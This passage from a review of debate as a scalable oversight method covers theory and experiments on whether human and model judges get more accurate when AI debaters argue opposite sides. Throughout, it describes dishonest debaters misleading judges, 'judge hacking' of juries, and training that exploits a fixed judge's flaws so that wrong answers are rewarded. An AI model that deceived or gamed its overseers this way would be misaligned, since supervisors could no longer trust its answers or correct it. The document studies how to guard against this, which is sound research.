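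Guan and Hou attribute the result to a structural mismatch between the incentives of the game and what this kind of training can find, but their experiment is too small to establish that. The main run had at most 100 iterations and updated the prover on every fifth, so the prover received no more than 20 updates, barely changed, and cannot have settled on any strategy, dishonest or otherwise. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation, so whether the protocol prevents it in practice remains untested. They did find that the models could not reliably split a claim into relevant parts, which is a more basic obstacle.

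Theory also gives reasons to expect trouble with more capable models. Lechner and colleagues constructed the case, described earlier, in which debaters rewarded for winning can be wrong a quarter of the time. The proposer chooses one of two answers and one of two arguments. One argument makes the judge give the right answer whatever the critic replies. The other makes the judge adopt whichever answer the critic's reply favours. If the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, and the critic habitually agrees with the proposer, the proposer wins every round and never has a reason to change. The false answer wins without any hidden flaw, because the critic has not learned to object.

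### When the judge is wrong

A dishonest debater can also win by steering the debate towards a question that the judge will answer wrongly. The opponent may then identify the flawed step and still lose. The theorems above offer little protection, because they treat human judgement as the standard of truth. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed for verdicts that vary at random, but left open the case where people are consistently wrong about some questions. In prover-estimator debate, an estimator that learned to predict the judge well would also predict the judge's mistakes, and so support them.

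Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, separates the debate protocol from the longer procedure it shortens. That procedure would put every small question in an argument to people and combine their answers. Carrying it out in full is impractical, so the debaters skip most of it. Even a perfect protocol can only return the answer the full procedure would have given, including any mistakes. A better protocol cannot make up for bad decisions about the underlying procedure, such as when to consult people and how to train them.

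Even occasional wrong verdicts are harmful, since each can cause several mistakes in the cases that Lechner and colleagues constructed. A jury might help. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, and Carro and colleagues had small groups of judges deliberate or vote after a debate. If three judges are each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 10 percent of the time. *SLMJury* gives a formula for partly correlated errors. If the errors of *K* judges have an average correlation of *c*, the variance of the panel's error is (1 + (*K* − 1)*c*)/*K* times that of a single judge. At a correlation of 0.5, three judges reduce the variance by a third, and a hundred judges reduce it by only about half.

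A diverse jury is therefore more promising than a large one, but it is hard to choose. To pick jurors whose mistakes do not overlap, the designer would need to know in advance which questions each of them gets wrong. Training debaters to win would also reward them for finding arguments that mislead most of the jury, which is a form of judge hacking. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to fall for such arguments. If each juror independently has a 60 percent chance of falling for an argument, a majority of a three-member jury falls for it 65 percent of the time, and a majority of an eleven-member jury 75 percent.

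## Does debate help human judges?

Early experiments on how well people judge real arguments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people an argument for the right answer, an argument for a wrong one, and 90 seconds with the passage. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, although short excerpts other people had picked from the passage did. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

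In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions from the same collection but hid the passages from the judge. The passages were science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, twelve of them from New York University's debating team. In a debate, one person argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Each turn could contain 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that the software marked as genuine. In consultancy, one person argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and had twice the space. In both formats, the judge could ask questions and decided after each round whether to continue. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

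| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 against itself (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 alone (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The ten-point difference between the human formats has a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 4 percent of the time if the formats were equally good. This is modest evidence, and the p-value slightly overstates it because the calculation treats the sessions as independent, although the same people judged many of them and several questions often came from one story. Consultancy also began four months after the debates did, with a somewhat different set of participants.

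With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference between debate and consultancy, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and 74 percent when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40 percent of the time. Michael and colleagues conclude that debate should become more useful as models get better at deception. This is plausible, but it extrapolates from a comparison between humans and GPT-4, which differ in much more than skill.

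The judges' confidence was also a problem. They stated a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Someone who said 50 percent immediately would score −1. The average was −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies. Judges of debates scored only slightly better than the 50 percent baseline, despite being right 84 percent of the time, because confident mistakes lower the score severely.

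### What hidden information explains

Michael and colleagues point to three changes that might explain why they found a gain and Parrish's group did not. Their judges could not see the story, so they had to rely on the debaters, whereas judges who can skim it may learn as much from the story as from the debate. The new debates also had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another reply, and the judges could ask questions. The experiment changed all three at once, so it cannot show how much each one mattered.

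Parrish and colleagues compared judges who read arguments with judges who read none, whereas Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for an answer and lied half the time. Michael's judges started with almost no idea of the answer. In 91 percent of debates, their opening probability was between 45 and 55 percent. Accuracy rose from about 50 percent to 74 percent with consultancy and 84 percent with debate, so most of the improvement came from hearing from someone who had read the story. Khan and colleagues, who also hid the text from judges, reported high accuracy for human judges in 2024.

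The remaining ten points seem to come from having an opponent. Debaters revealed 3.5 percent of the story on average and consultants 5.8 percent, so the judges in debates did better with less evidence. In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which an opponent would have had every reason to quote. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's lies.

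Hiding the source does not guarantee a good result, however. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. One model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, but 41 percent when it spoke second (p < 0.001), so overall they did little better than guessing. Changing how one side presented its case also moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (p = 0.002).

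The effect of speaking order is less certain than its p-value suggests, because there were only four stories and the order was fixed within each. The comparison is therefore between two stories and two others. The experimenters also made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed, and judges could not question the debaters. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. That fits the early finding that excerpts helped but arguments did not, although physical evidence may have been more decisive in the easier stories.

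### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, which people have strong views about, unlike a science-fiction story they haven't read. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on it and 34 sceptics. They assessed whether specific claims were true, for example that home-made cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, using reference sources. Each session had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

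| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges did ten points better overall with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). Both mainstream and sceptical judges gained seven points from debate, but consultancy made the mainstream judges worse. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points, p = 0.2), a difference that Rahman and colleagues stress. A direct test of whether prior belief changed debate's advantage was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

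Consultants often talked judges out of correct answers. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49.3 percent of the time. In Rahman and colleagues' own data, judges who initially disagreed with the consultant adopted its answer in about 60 percent of sessions, which counts against their suggestion that people often resist a consultant who disagrees with them. Judges switched more often when the consultant was right (75 percent) than when it was wrong (51 percent), but the difference was too small to make up for the correct answers they gave up.

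Debate also made the judges' stated confidence more accurate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying "50 percent" would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after consultancy. When Rahman and colleagues extended the human study to claims about climate change, debate's advantage over consultancy ranged from 4 to 10 percent across the two subjects.

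Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and "mirror" molecules, which are reversed copies of natural biological ones. Each of the 507 participants attended only one session, so nobody could learn from one debate how to judge the next. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no special source to consult. Accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028), but did not change significantly under consultancy, where it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent (p = 1.0).

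The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because people in the debate condition happened to start ten points lower. Their starting score was worse than chance, so even random answers afterwards would have raised it to about 50 percent. The two final scores differ by nine points, which is similar to the gaps that Michael's and Rahman's teams found. Each of the five conditions had only about a hundred people, so each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Two other groups read debates of the same kind and then discussed them. One improved from 52.0 to 63.0 percent (p = 0.118) and the other from 50.5 to 54.3 percent (p = 1.0). Scores rose in all three groups, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

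Combining verdicts helped somewhat. When votes were weighted by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it (p = 0.028). With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent (p = 0.028). Carro and colleagues calculated these results afterwards from verdicts people had already given. Individuals in the same conditions were right 61.3 percent of the time after the debate, so weighted voting added about four points. Discussing the question did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

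In these debates, people's confidence was a useful sign of whether their verdicts were right. Verdicts held with at least 85 percent confidence were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up only 28 percent of the total. A developer could use only the confident verdicts for training, but that would discard most of the human effort.

### Would people do better to trust the model?

The consultants in these experiments were assigned sides, so trusting them was no better than guessing. In open consultancy, where a model argues for the answer it chose, trusting the model is a much stronger baseline. Suppose a person answers 100 questions with two options each. They know 20 of the answers and guess the rest, so they score about 60. A model gets 75 percent right. If the person answers the 20 they know and copies the model on the other 80, they score about 80, higher than either alone, without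 having caught any errors. If the model also got those 20 right, the person would add nothing to the score.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspect that this strategy explains part of an influential 2022 result in which people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people working alone. On the factual questions in that experiment, people were right more often when they exchanged fewer messages with the model, and most often when they exchanged none.

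In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and let them chat with GPT-3.5, which alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who only chatted with it scored 69 percent, significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003). Those who also saw a one-turn debate, with an argument for each answer, scored 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model (p = 0.37). The debates may have stopped people from rejecting the model's correct answers, but people who saw them still did no better than the model alone.

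The main experiment tested research advice instead of debate. For each of 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Those with suggestions scored 73 percent and those without scored 74 percent (p = 0.19), while GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even where it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

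This matters for debate because a judge may know, or guess, which answer the model would normally give. Hiding that answer might help, but in ordinary use people usually see it before they wonder whether to check it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy. They did not test debates with several turns. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, including Recchia, study free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

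### Replacing the people with models

Rahman's and Carro's groups also tried models as judges. Some of these models were told to hold particular beliefs, to imitate the human participants. The results seem to conflict.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | GPT-4o, with reference sources | Claude Opus 4.5, without a special source |
| Beliefs given to judges | A personal profile that included views on COVID-19 | A true or false belief about the topic under debate |
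| Accuracy with those beliefs | GPT-4o: 78.5% after debate | Claude Sonnet 4: 52.3% before debate, 50.8% after |
| Accuracy without them | GPT-4o: 69.8% after debate | GPT-5.2: 84.9% before, 90.4% after (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4: 85.3% before, 79.0% after (p = 0.068) |
| Debate or consultancy? | Debate was better for every type of judge | No significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 is not significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it fell slightly more under consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent (p = 0.041). The failure was clearer for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, which dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 percent after debate (p < 0.01).

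Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, while Carro and colleagues compared each judge's answer with its own earlier one. These comparisons differ because a judge can do better with debate than with a dishonest consultant and still do no better than alone. Carro's judges also had less to learn. Without assigned beliefs, the larger models already answered about 85 percent or more of the questions correctly, whereas Rahman's debaters could bring in evidence from their sources. This is the hidden-information effect again. Kenton and colleagues likewise found in 2024 that debate helped model judges little when nothing was hidden from them.

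The assigned beliefs probably account for much of the rest. The false beliefs in Carro's experiment bore directly on the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judges who received them began with 13.1 percent right and fell to 8.1 percent after debate. The judges were instructed to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to abandon it for a good enough reason, so a judge that ignored the debate may have been playing its assigned role. GPT-4o, the one model that both groups used as a judge with assigned beliefs, did improve in Carro's experiment, from 53.8 to 60.9 percent (p = 0.022).

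Carro and colleagues also had panels of models discuss each debate before giving a final verdict. In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4 alone, outnumbered judges with the true belief gave up the correct answer 25.8 percent of the time, while outnumbered judges with the false belief adopted it 17.7 percent of the time. In seven-judge panels the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent. The wrong side may have been more persuasive, or the false-belief judges may have followed their instructions more rigidly. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personal profiles. With seven judges, 11.1 percent of outnumbered judges with the true belief gave up the correct answer and 27.8 percent of those with the false belief adopted it, and discussion raised the panel members' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent (p = 0.006).

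## When does debate help a weaker model judge a stronger one?

Most experiments on weak judges use a small or older model in place of the human supervisor, because it is cheaper and faster than recruiting people. The results are mixed, like those of Carro and colleagues, whose model judges gained from debate in some settings and lost accuracy in others. Much of the difference depends on whether the judge lacks a document that the debaters can read or lacks the ability to work out the answer.

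### When the judge cannot see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the strongest early result in favour of debate. It reused the design of Michael's team, in which the judge cannot see the story but quotations from it are verified. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds.

| Judge | Accuracy alone | With consultancy | With debate |
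|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5 percent, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between that score and the score of a judge that knew nothing about the story.

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making debaters more persuasive. Instead of training them, they had a debater write several versions of each argument and another model pick the most persuasive one. Debaters that won more often also made the judge more accurate, because the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. Consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate as they became more persuasive. This is evidence for the 2018 conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, all the models' training had encouraged honesty, which may have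 made them worse at lying.

The quotations may explain much of the gain. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Khan's judges seemed to do better with the verified quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, and that extra rounds did not help. If so, the debaters helped the judge mainly by finding quotations in the story.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton's team ran debates on nine sets of questions, only three of which hid an article from the judge. The others covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was used for the debaters, and four models served as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout when the consultant was assigned a side to argue.

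The comparison with the judge alone gave different results, which varied by task and judge. When the judge could not see the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, although all of them did better reading the article than with debate. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no stronger than the judge.

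Kenton and colleagues then read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. In these debates, the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, as the theory predicts, but the judge failed to use that information.

### Letting the consultant choose its answer

Debate's lead over consultancy is hard to interpret when experimenters assign the sides. In a debate, one speaker always defends the right answer, whereas in half of consultancies the judge hears only the case for a wrong one. Debate could therefore do better because the judge always hears the case for the right answer, even if the exchange between the two sides adds nothing.

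*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of having the sides answer each other. It uses 620 expert-level exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Weak judges scored 19.6 percent alone, 49.2 percent after a debate, and 57.0 percent after reading two arguments that the models had written without seeing each other's. Debate led to lower scores than the separate arguments in eight of the twelve combinations of judge, models and question set.

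A third format, in which the two models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers, scored 62.1 percent. Always choosing the more accurate model's answer would have scored 64.6 percent. The format also involved little oversight, because the models almost always ended up agreeing and a GPT-4o-mini judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are trying to find the truth, which a supervisor cannot take for granted.

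Open consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues credit to the researcher Fabien Roger, addresses the unfair comparison more directly, because debate is no longer compared with a model that was told to argue for a wrong answer. The matching form of debate is *open debate*, in which one debater picks its answer and the other has to oppose it.

Kenton's team compared open consultancy with open debate by selecting sessions in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught far more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same where nothing was hidden from the judge, and open consultancy was more accurate where the article was hidden. Which protocol is preferable depends on which mistake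 does more harm. In training, accepting a wrong answer is worse because the reward teaches the model to repeat it, whereas failing to reward a right answer mostly wastes an example.

### Eight tests with newer models

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate with more capable models and hid nothing from the judge. Their main baseline was open consultancy, in which only the proposer speaks. In debate, a critic reads the proposer's solution, decides whether it agrees, and explains why. Both then make two further speeches before the judge decides whether the solution is right.

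The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid. A program can check the answers to both kinds of task. The experiment covered five pairings of a debater model, which played both proposer and critic, with a judge from the same developer. Alone, the debaters solved between 60 and 74 percent of the tasks, and the judges solved between 12.5 and 65 percent.

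Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which penalises a judge that simply trusts the proposer. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, "right" and "wrong". Each F1 score is 2*h*/(2*h* + *f* + *m*), where *h* is the number of solutions correctly given the label, *f* is the number incorrectly given it, and *m* is the number that should have been given it but were not. If 60 out of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 60 percent. Its F1 score is 0.75 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

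In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairings on mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. In the "solution only" column, the judge sees only the task and the proposer's solution.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate without rebuttals | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
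| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

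On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairings. For the other two, the differences were 1.4 points (p = 0.23) and −0.2 points (p = 0.93), and the margins of error rule out a gain of more than about 4 points.

On code, debate's gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and do its own check. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose by about 8 points and the debate score by about 1, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points. About half of the original lead therefore came from a prompt that handicapped consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure, so they report gains of 7 to 16 points. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt.

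The judges improved mostly at identifying wrong solutions. On the three successful pairings, the F1 score for the label "wrong" rose by 21 to 25 points, while the score for "right" rose by only 4 to 7. The judges Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B initially approved too many wrong solutions, whereas Opus 4.5 rejected many right ones. When Opus 4.5 could read the critic's opening statement, its approval rate for right solutions rose by 33 percentage points.

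A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to the use of macro-F1. The measure favours judges that use both labels about equally often, so debate could raise the score just by making the judge say "wrong" more often, even at random. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect would account for about one of the 14 points gained by the larger Qwen pairing on code. Ordinary accuracy also rose on all three successful pairings, by 7.6 points on code and about 11 on puzzles, though these gains were smaller than those in macro-F1.

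The mathematics results show that even open consultancy can be too weak a baseline. Debate scored above consultancy for all three pairings, but the proposers' speeches in consultancy had made the judges less accurate than they were with the solution alone, by persuading them to agree. Compared with the "solution only" column, debate scored 5 points higher for the larger Qwen pairing, the same for gpt-oss and 5 points lower for the smaller Qwen pairing. Debate clearly beat a judge that only read the solution in about half of the eight tests.

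### A better critic, and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

On code and puzzles, the critic scored clearly higher than the unaided judge in the three successful pairings, and the judge scored within 3 points of the critic after reading it. In the other two pairings, the critic scored slightly lower than the unaided judge (gpt-oss) or only 0.7 points higher (the smaller Qwen pairing), so the judge had almost nothing to gain from it.

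Whether debate helped in this experiment depended on whether the critic could check solutions better than the judge could. People often argue for debate on the grounds that checking a solution is easier than finding one, but that does not explain these results. Every debater scored higher at checking (76 to 91 percent) than at solving (60 to 74 percent), including those in the pairings where debate failed.

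To see how judges used the critic, Elasky and colleagues sampled correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The judges in the successful pairings did so in 88 to 100 percent of cases in both consultancy and full debate. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 82 percent of cases in consultancy but only 31 percent in debate, and Qwen3-4B in 67 percent and 53 percent. When there was a critic, these two judges tended to report what each side had said and pick one.

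The evidence that good judges really check is weaker than these percentages suggest, because a judge can write out a check and still end up with the critic's answer. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 87.5 percent when the critic was right and 46.6 percent when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly "rubber stamping" a more accurate critic.

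Checking does not always improve a verdict either. In some of the code debates, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a solution worked, but the judge rejected it because of a counterexample it had invented, often with arithmetic mistakes. A small 2026 experiment found a related problem. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about fictional countries, using a page of notes that the judge could not see. The judge could ask a limited number of factual questions to another model, which had the notes and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

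| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The judge did worse when it could ask a few questions than when it could ask none. Sometimes it asked about a true statement from the honest side and got a misleading "no". In one case, the notes recorded that a penalty had been paid but did not mention whether anyone disputed it, and the answering model replied "no" when asked if it was paid without dispute. The 8B judge more often confirmed something true but irrelevant that the dishonest side had said, and then trusted that side on everything else. The first problem is partly a fault in the answering model, but the second would remain even with perfect answers, because the judge has to know which claim decides the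 dispute. The result for 20 questions comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the other results.

The proposed condition is still a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say themselves, because they derived it from the same five pairings it explains. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether either part would be enough on its own. The critic and judge also always came from the same model family. A critic from another developer might notice errors that all the models in the judge's family miss, or might explain errors in a way the judge finds harder to follow.

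### Rebuttals made no measurable difference

Full debate and debate without rebuttals have similar scores in nearly every row of the table. In the three successful pairings on code and puzzles, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases. The whole benefit came from the critic's opening statement. The largest difference was for the smaller Qwen pairing on mathematics, where the score was 5 points lower with rebuttals.

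In earlier work, Kenton's team also found in 2024 that cutting debates from three turns to one had no significant effect, and extra rounds did not help Khan's judges. A solution, one independent criticism and a verdict seem to work as well as a longer exchange for labelling answers, with less text.

This result fits poorly with the theory, in which replies to replies let a judge settle questions far beyond its own ability. One possible reason is that these tasks don't need such replies. A single failing test input is enough to show that a program is wrong, and the judge can try it immediately. Another possible reason is that the models had never been trained in rebuttal. Whether reinforcement learning on debates would change this is a separate question.

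The benefit seems to depend on criticism in particular, not just on more text. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, on two of the code pairings. Compared with one consultant, the score was 2.1 points higher for the larger Qwen pairing (p = 0.24) and 5.6 points lower for the smaller one (p = 0.003).

### Is a critic that may agree still an opponent?

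The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also objected, more fundamentally, that a critic free to agree with the proposer isn't debating, and wrote that "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Scalable oversight is supposed to work when a model is trying to mislead its supervisor, but no model in this experiment had a reason to mislead.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that their format is not adversarial. They chose it because a critic told to disagree would have to invent objections to correct answers, which would make the comparison with open consultancy unfair in the other direction. They plan to train models on both a strictly adversarial game and a mixed one, in which the proposer and critic compete for reward only when they disagree, and both lose if they agree on a wrong answer.

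The reply is a defence of the experiment as a test of labelling, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the critic counts as an opponent. But the objection still applies to safety, because a judge whose recall drops below one half when an honest critic makes a mistake would probably do no better against a deceptive critic.

### A better debater or a better judge?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how success in debate changes as models become more capable. Thirteen models took turns as judge and as debaters, and the researchers compared each model's results with its Elo rating on a public chatbot leaderboard. In chess, where Elo ratings come from, a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games out of eleven.

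More capable models were better judges on three of the four sets of questions. Greater capability did not help debaters win against the judge, presumably because an honest debater improves along with a dishonest one. On the fourth set, neither the judge's skill nor the debaters' skill made much difference. If the pattern holds, progress in AI would help the judge in a debate more than the dishonest debater.

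Engels and colleagues then used these trends to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger, if necessary through a chain of models that each supervise a slightly stronger one. The estimate was 51.7 percent for debate and 9.4 to 13.5 percent for three other games, such as finding malicious code hidden in a program. But a judge that guesses at random wins half of all debates, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Compared with that baseline, 51.7 percent means almost no oversight. The estimate also rests on only 20 questions per set.

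The three studies that varied the debaters' strength differ somewhat on its effect. Khan's team found that stronger debaters made judges considerably more accurate, Kenton's found a small effect that was clearer when an article was hidden, and Engels's found roughly none. Stronger judges did better in all three studies.

Elasky and colleagues tested most directly how much a better judge helps. On the code problems, they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, which was already the proposer and critic. The score for judging the solution alone, without a critic, rose from 66.1 to 80.1. The score for full debate barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7, and its lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Anyone who trusts the stronger model could therefore get most of the benefit by making it the judge. Debate is more useful to a supervisor who doesn't trust that model to make the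 final decision, but a judge that copies the critic is also most dangerous for that supervisor.

### A check to run before relying on a debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both halves of their condition before using debate to label answers. In practice this could work as follows.

1. Collect tasks like the ones the system will face, with known answers, and have the proposer solve them. Ask the judge to label each solution without help, and ask the critic to label the same solutions. If the critic is not clearly more accurate, a debate is unlikely to help.
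2. Show the judge the critic's opening statement and see whether its labels improve. Then repeat the test with some deliberately false criticisms, and read a sample of the verdicts to see whether the judge tried the critic's counterexample or only repeated it. A judge that copies a good critic will pass the ordinary test and fail this one.

Elasky and colleagues don't propose including the false criticisms, but their recall figures suggest that leaving them out would be risky. A few dozen examples would also reveal very little, since the margin of error on debate's gain was 8 to 10 points either way with 120 puzzles and still nearly 4 with 976 programming problems.

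Known answers are easy to find for programming problems but may not exist for a research plan or an experimental design. A developer would then have to run the check on easier tasks or on old cases whose outcome is now clear. A critic that beats the judge on those may not beat it on the questions the developer wanted debated.

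## Does training models to win debates improve their answers?

A judge that occasionally accepts a wrong solution does limited damage when a developer only uses it to label answers. It does more damage in training, because its verdicts shape the model's later answers. Suppose one wrong solution in a hundred contains the phrase "this is a standard result", and the judge accepts it for that reason. Reinforcement learning makes the phrase more common, so the judge repeats the mistake more often, which reinforces the phrase further. The judge cannot adapt, because developers normally keep it fixed during training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent that source is.

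Debate adds a critic whose reward rises when the proposer's falls. If the proposer's wording hides a gap in its reasoning, the critic gains by pointing out the gap, and it can learn to counter new tricks as the proposer finds them. But the critic's reward, like the proposer's, depends on the judge's verdict, so the critic has an equal incentive to learn tricks that mislead the judge.

### Better debaters, same answers

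In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had adjusted to give more realistic probabilities. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches and played out the rest of the debate from each. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side, which did not require knowing which side was right.

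With this training, the model's chance of beating an average opponent from the same run rose from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 0.000001). Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

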